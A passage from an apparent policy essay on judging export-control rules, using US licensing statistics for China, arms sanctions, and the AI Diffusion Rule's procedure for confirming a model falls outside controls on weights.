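Even complete licensing files would need careful handling. According to the Offices of Inspector General, exporters submitted 1,722 applications to send civilian items to China in fiscal year 2005. The government approved 1,058, refused 26 and returned 332 without action. Among the applications it approved or refused, someone who guessed "approved" every time would have been right in

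1,058 ÷ (1,058 + 26) ≈ 98 percent

of cases without reading a single file. For military items, the pattern was reversed. In fiscal year 2004 the State Department refused 63 of 73 applications for China, so always guessing "refused" would have been right 86 percent of the time. The main reason for the difference is that the United States has banned arms exports to China since the Tiananmen Square killings in 1989. An evaluator who took the refusals as a measure of technical danger would mostly be measuring the effect of those sanctions.

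The files would also omit everything that exporters had classified, correctly or not, as needing no licence, and the sales that companies abandoned because they expected a refusal.

### Rules without a data set

The written rules don't have this problem, because an evaluator can judge a definition without knowing how officials applied it in private cases. The 400 MHz example is useful because it is explicit enough for readers to find its gaps, such as what happens when D arrives without E. The garage door opener example is similarly explicit about "specially designed". Published opinions can also help when they explain a general point, such as the 2014 opinion in BIS's selection on the scope of its general rule for technology.

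A rule can be instructive even if few people have used it. In the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a procedure for confirming that an AI model falls outside the rule's control on weights. A developer can ask BIS to confirm that its model was trained with less computation than it would take to match the most advanced published model, judged by an average of widely used benchmarks. The procedure is still in the text BIS publishes, despite the later move to rescind the rule.

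An evaluator can see from the text alone that this test, like the proposed scale for jailbreaks, has a baseline that rises whenever someone publishes a better model. The text also shows that the test depends on which benchmarks BIS counts as widely used, and that it would treat two models with the same average as equal even if only one was good at biology.

Easterbrook suggested that the State Department keep its general description of military riflescopes and add the models it had already tested, introduced by "including but not limited to". Exporters would then know how officials had applied the description so far, and the department could still control a scope it had not yet seen.
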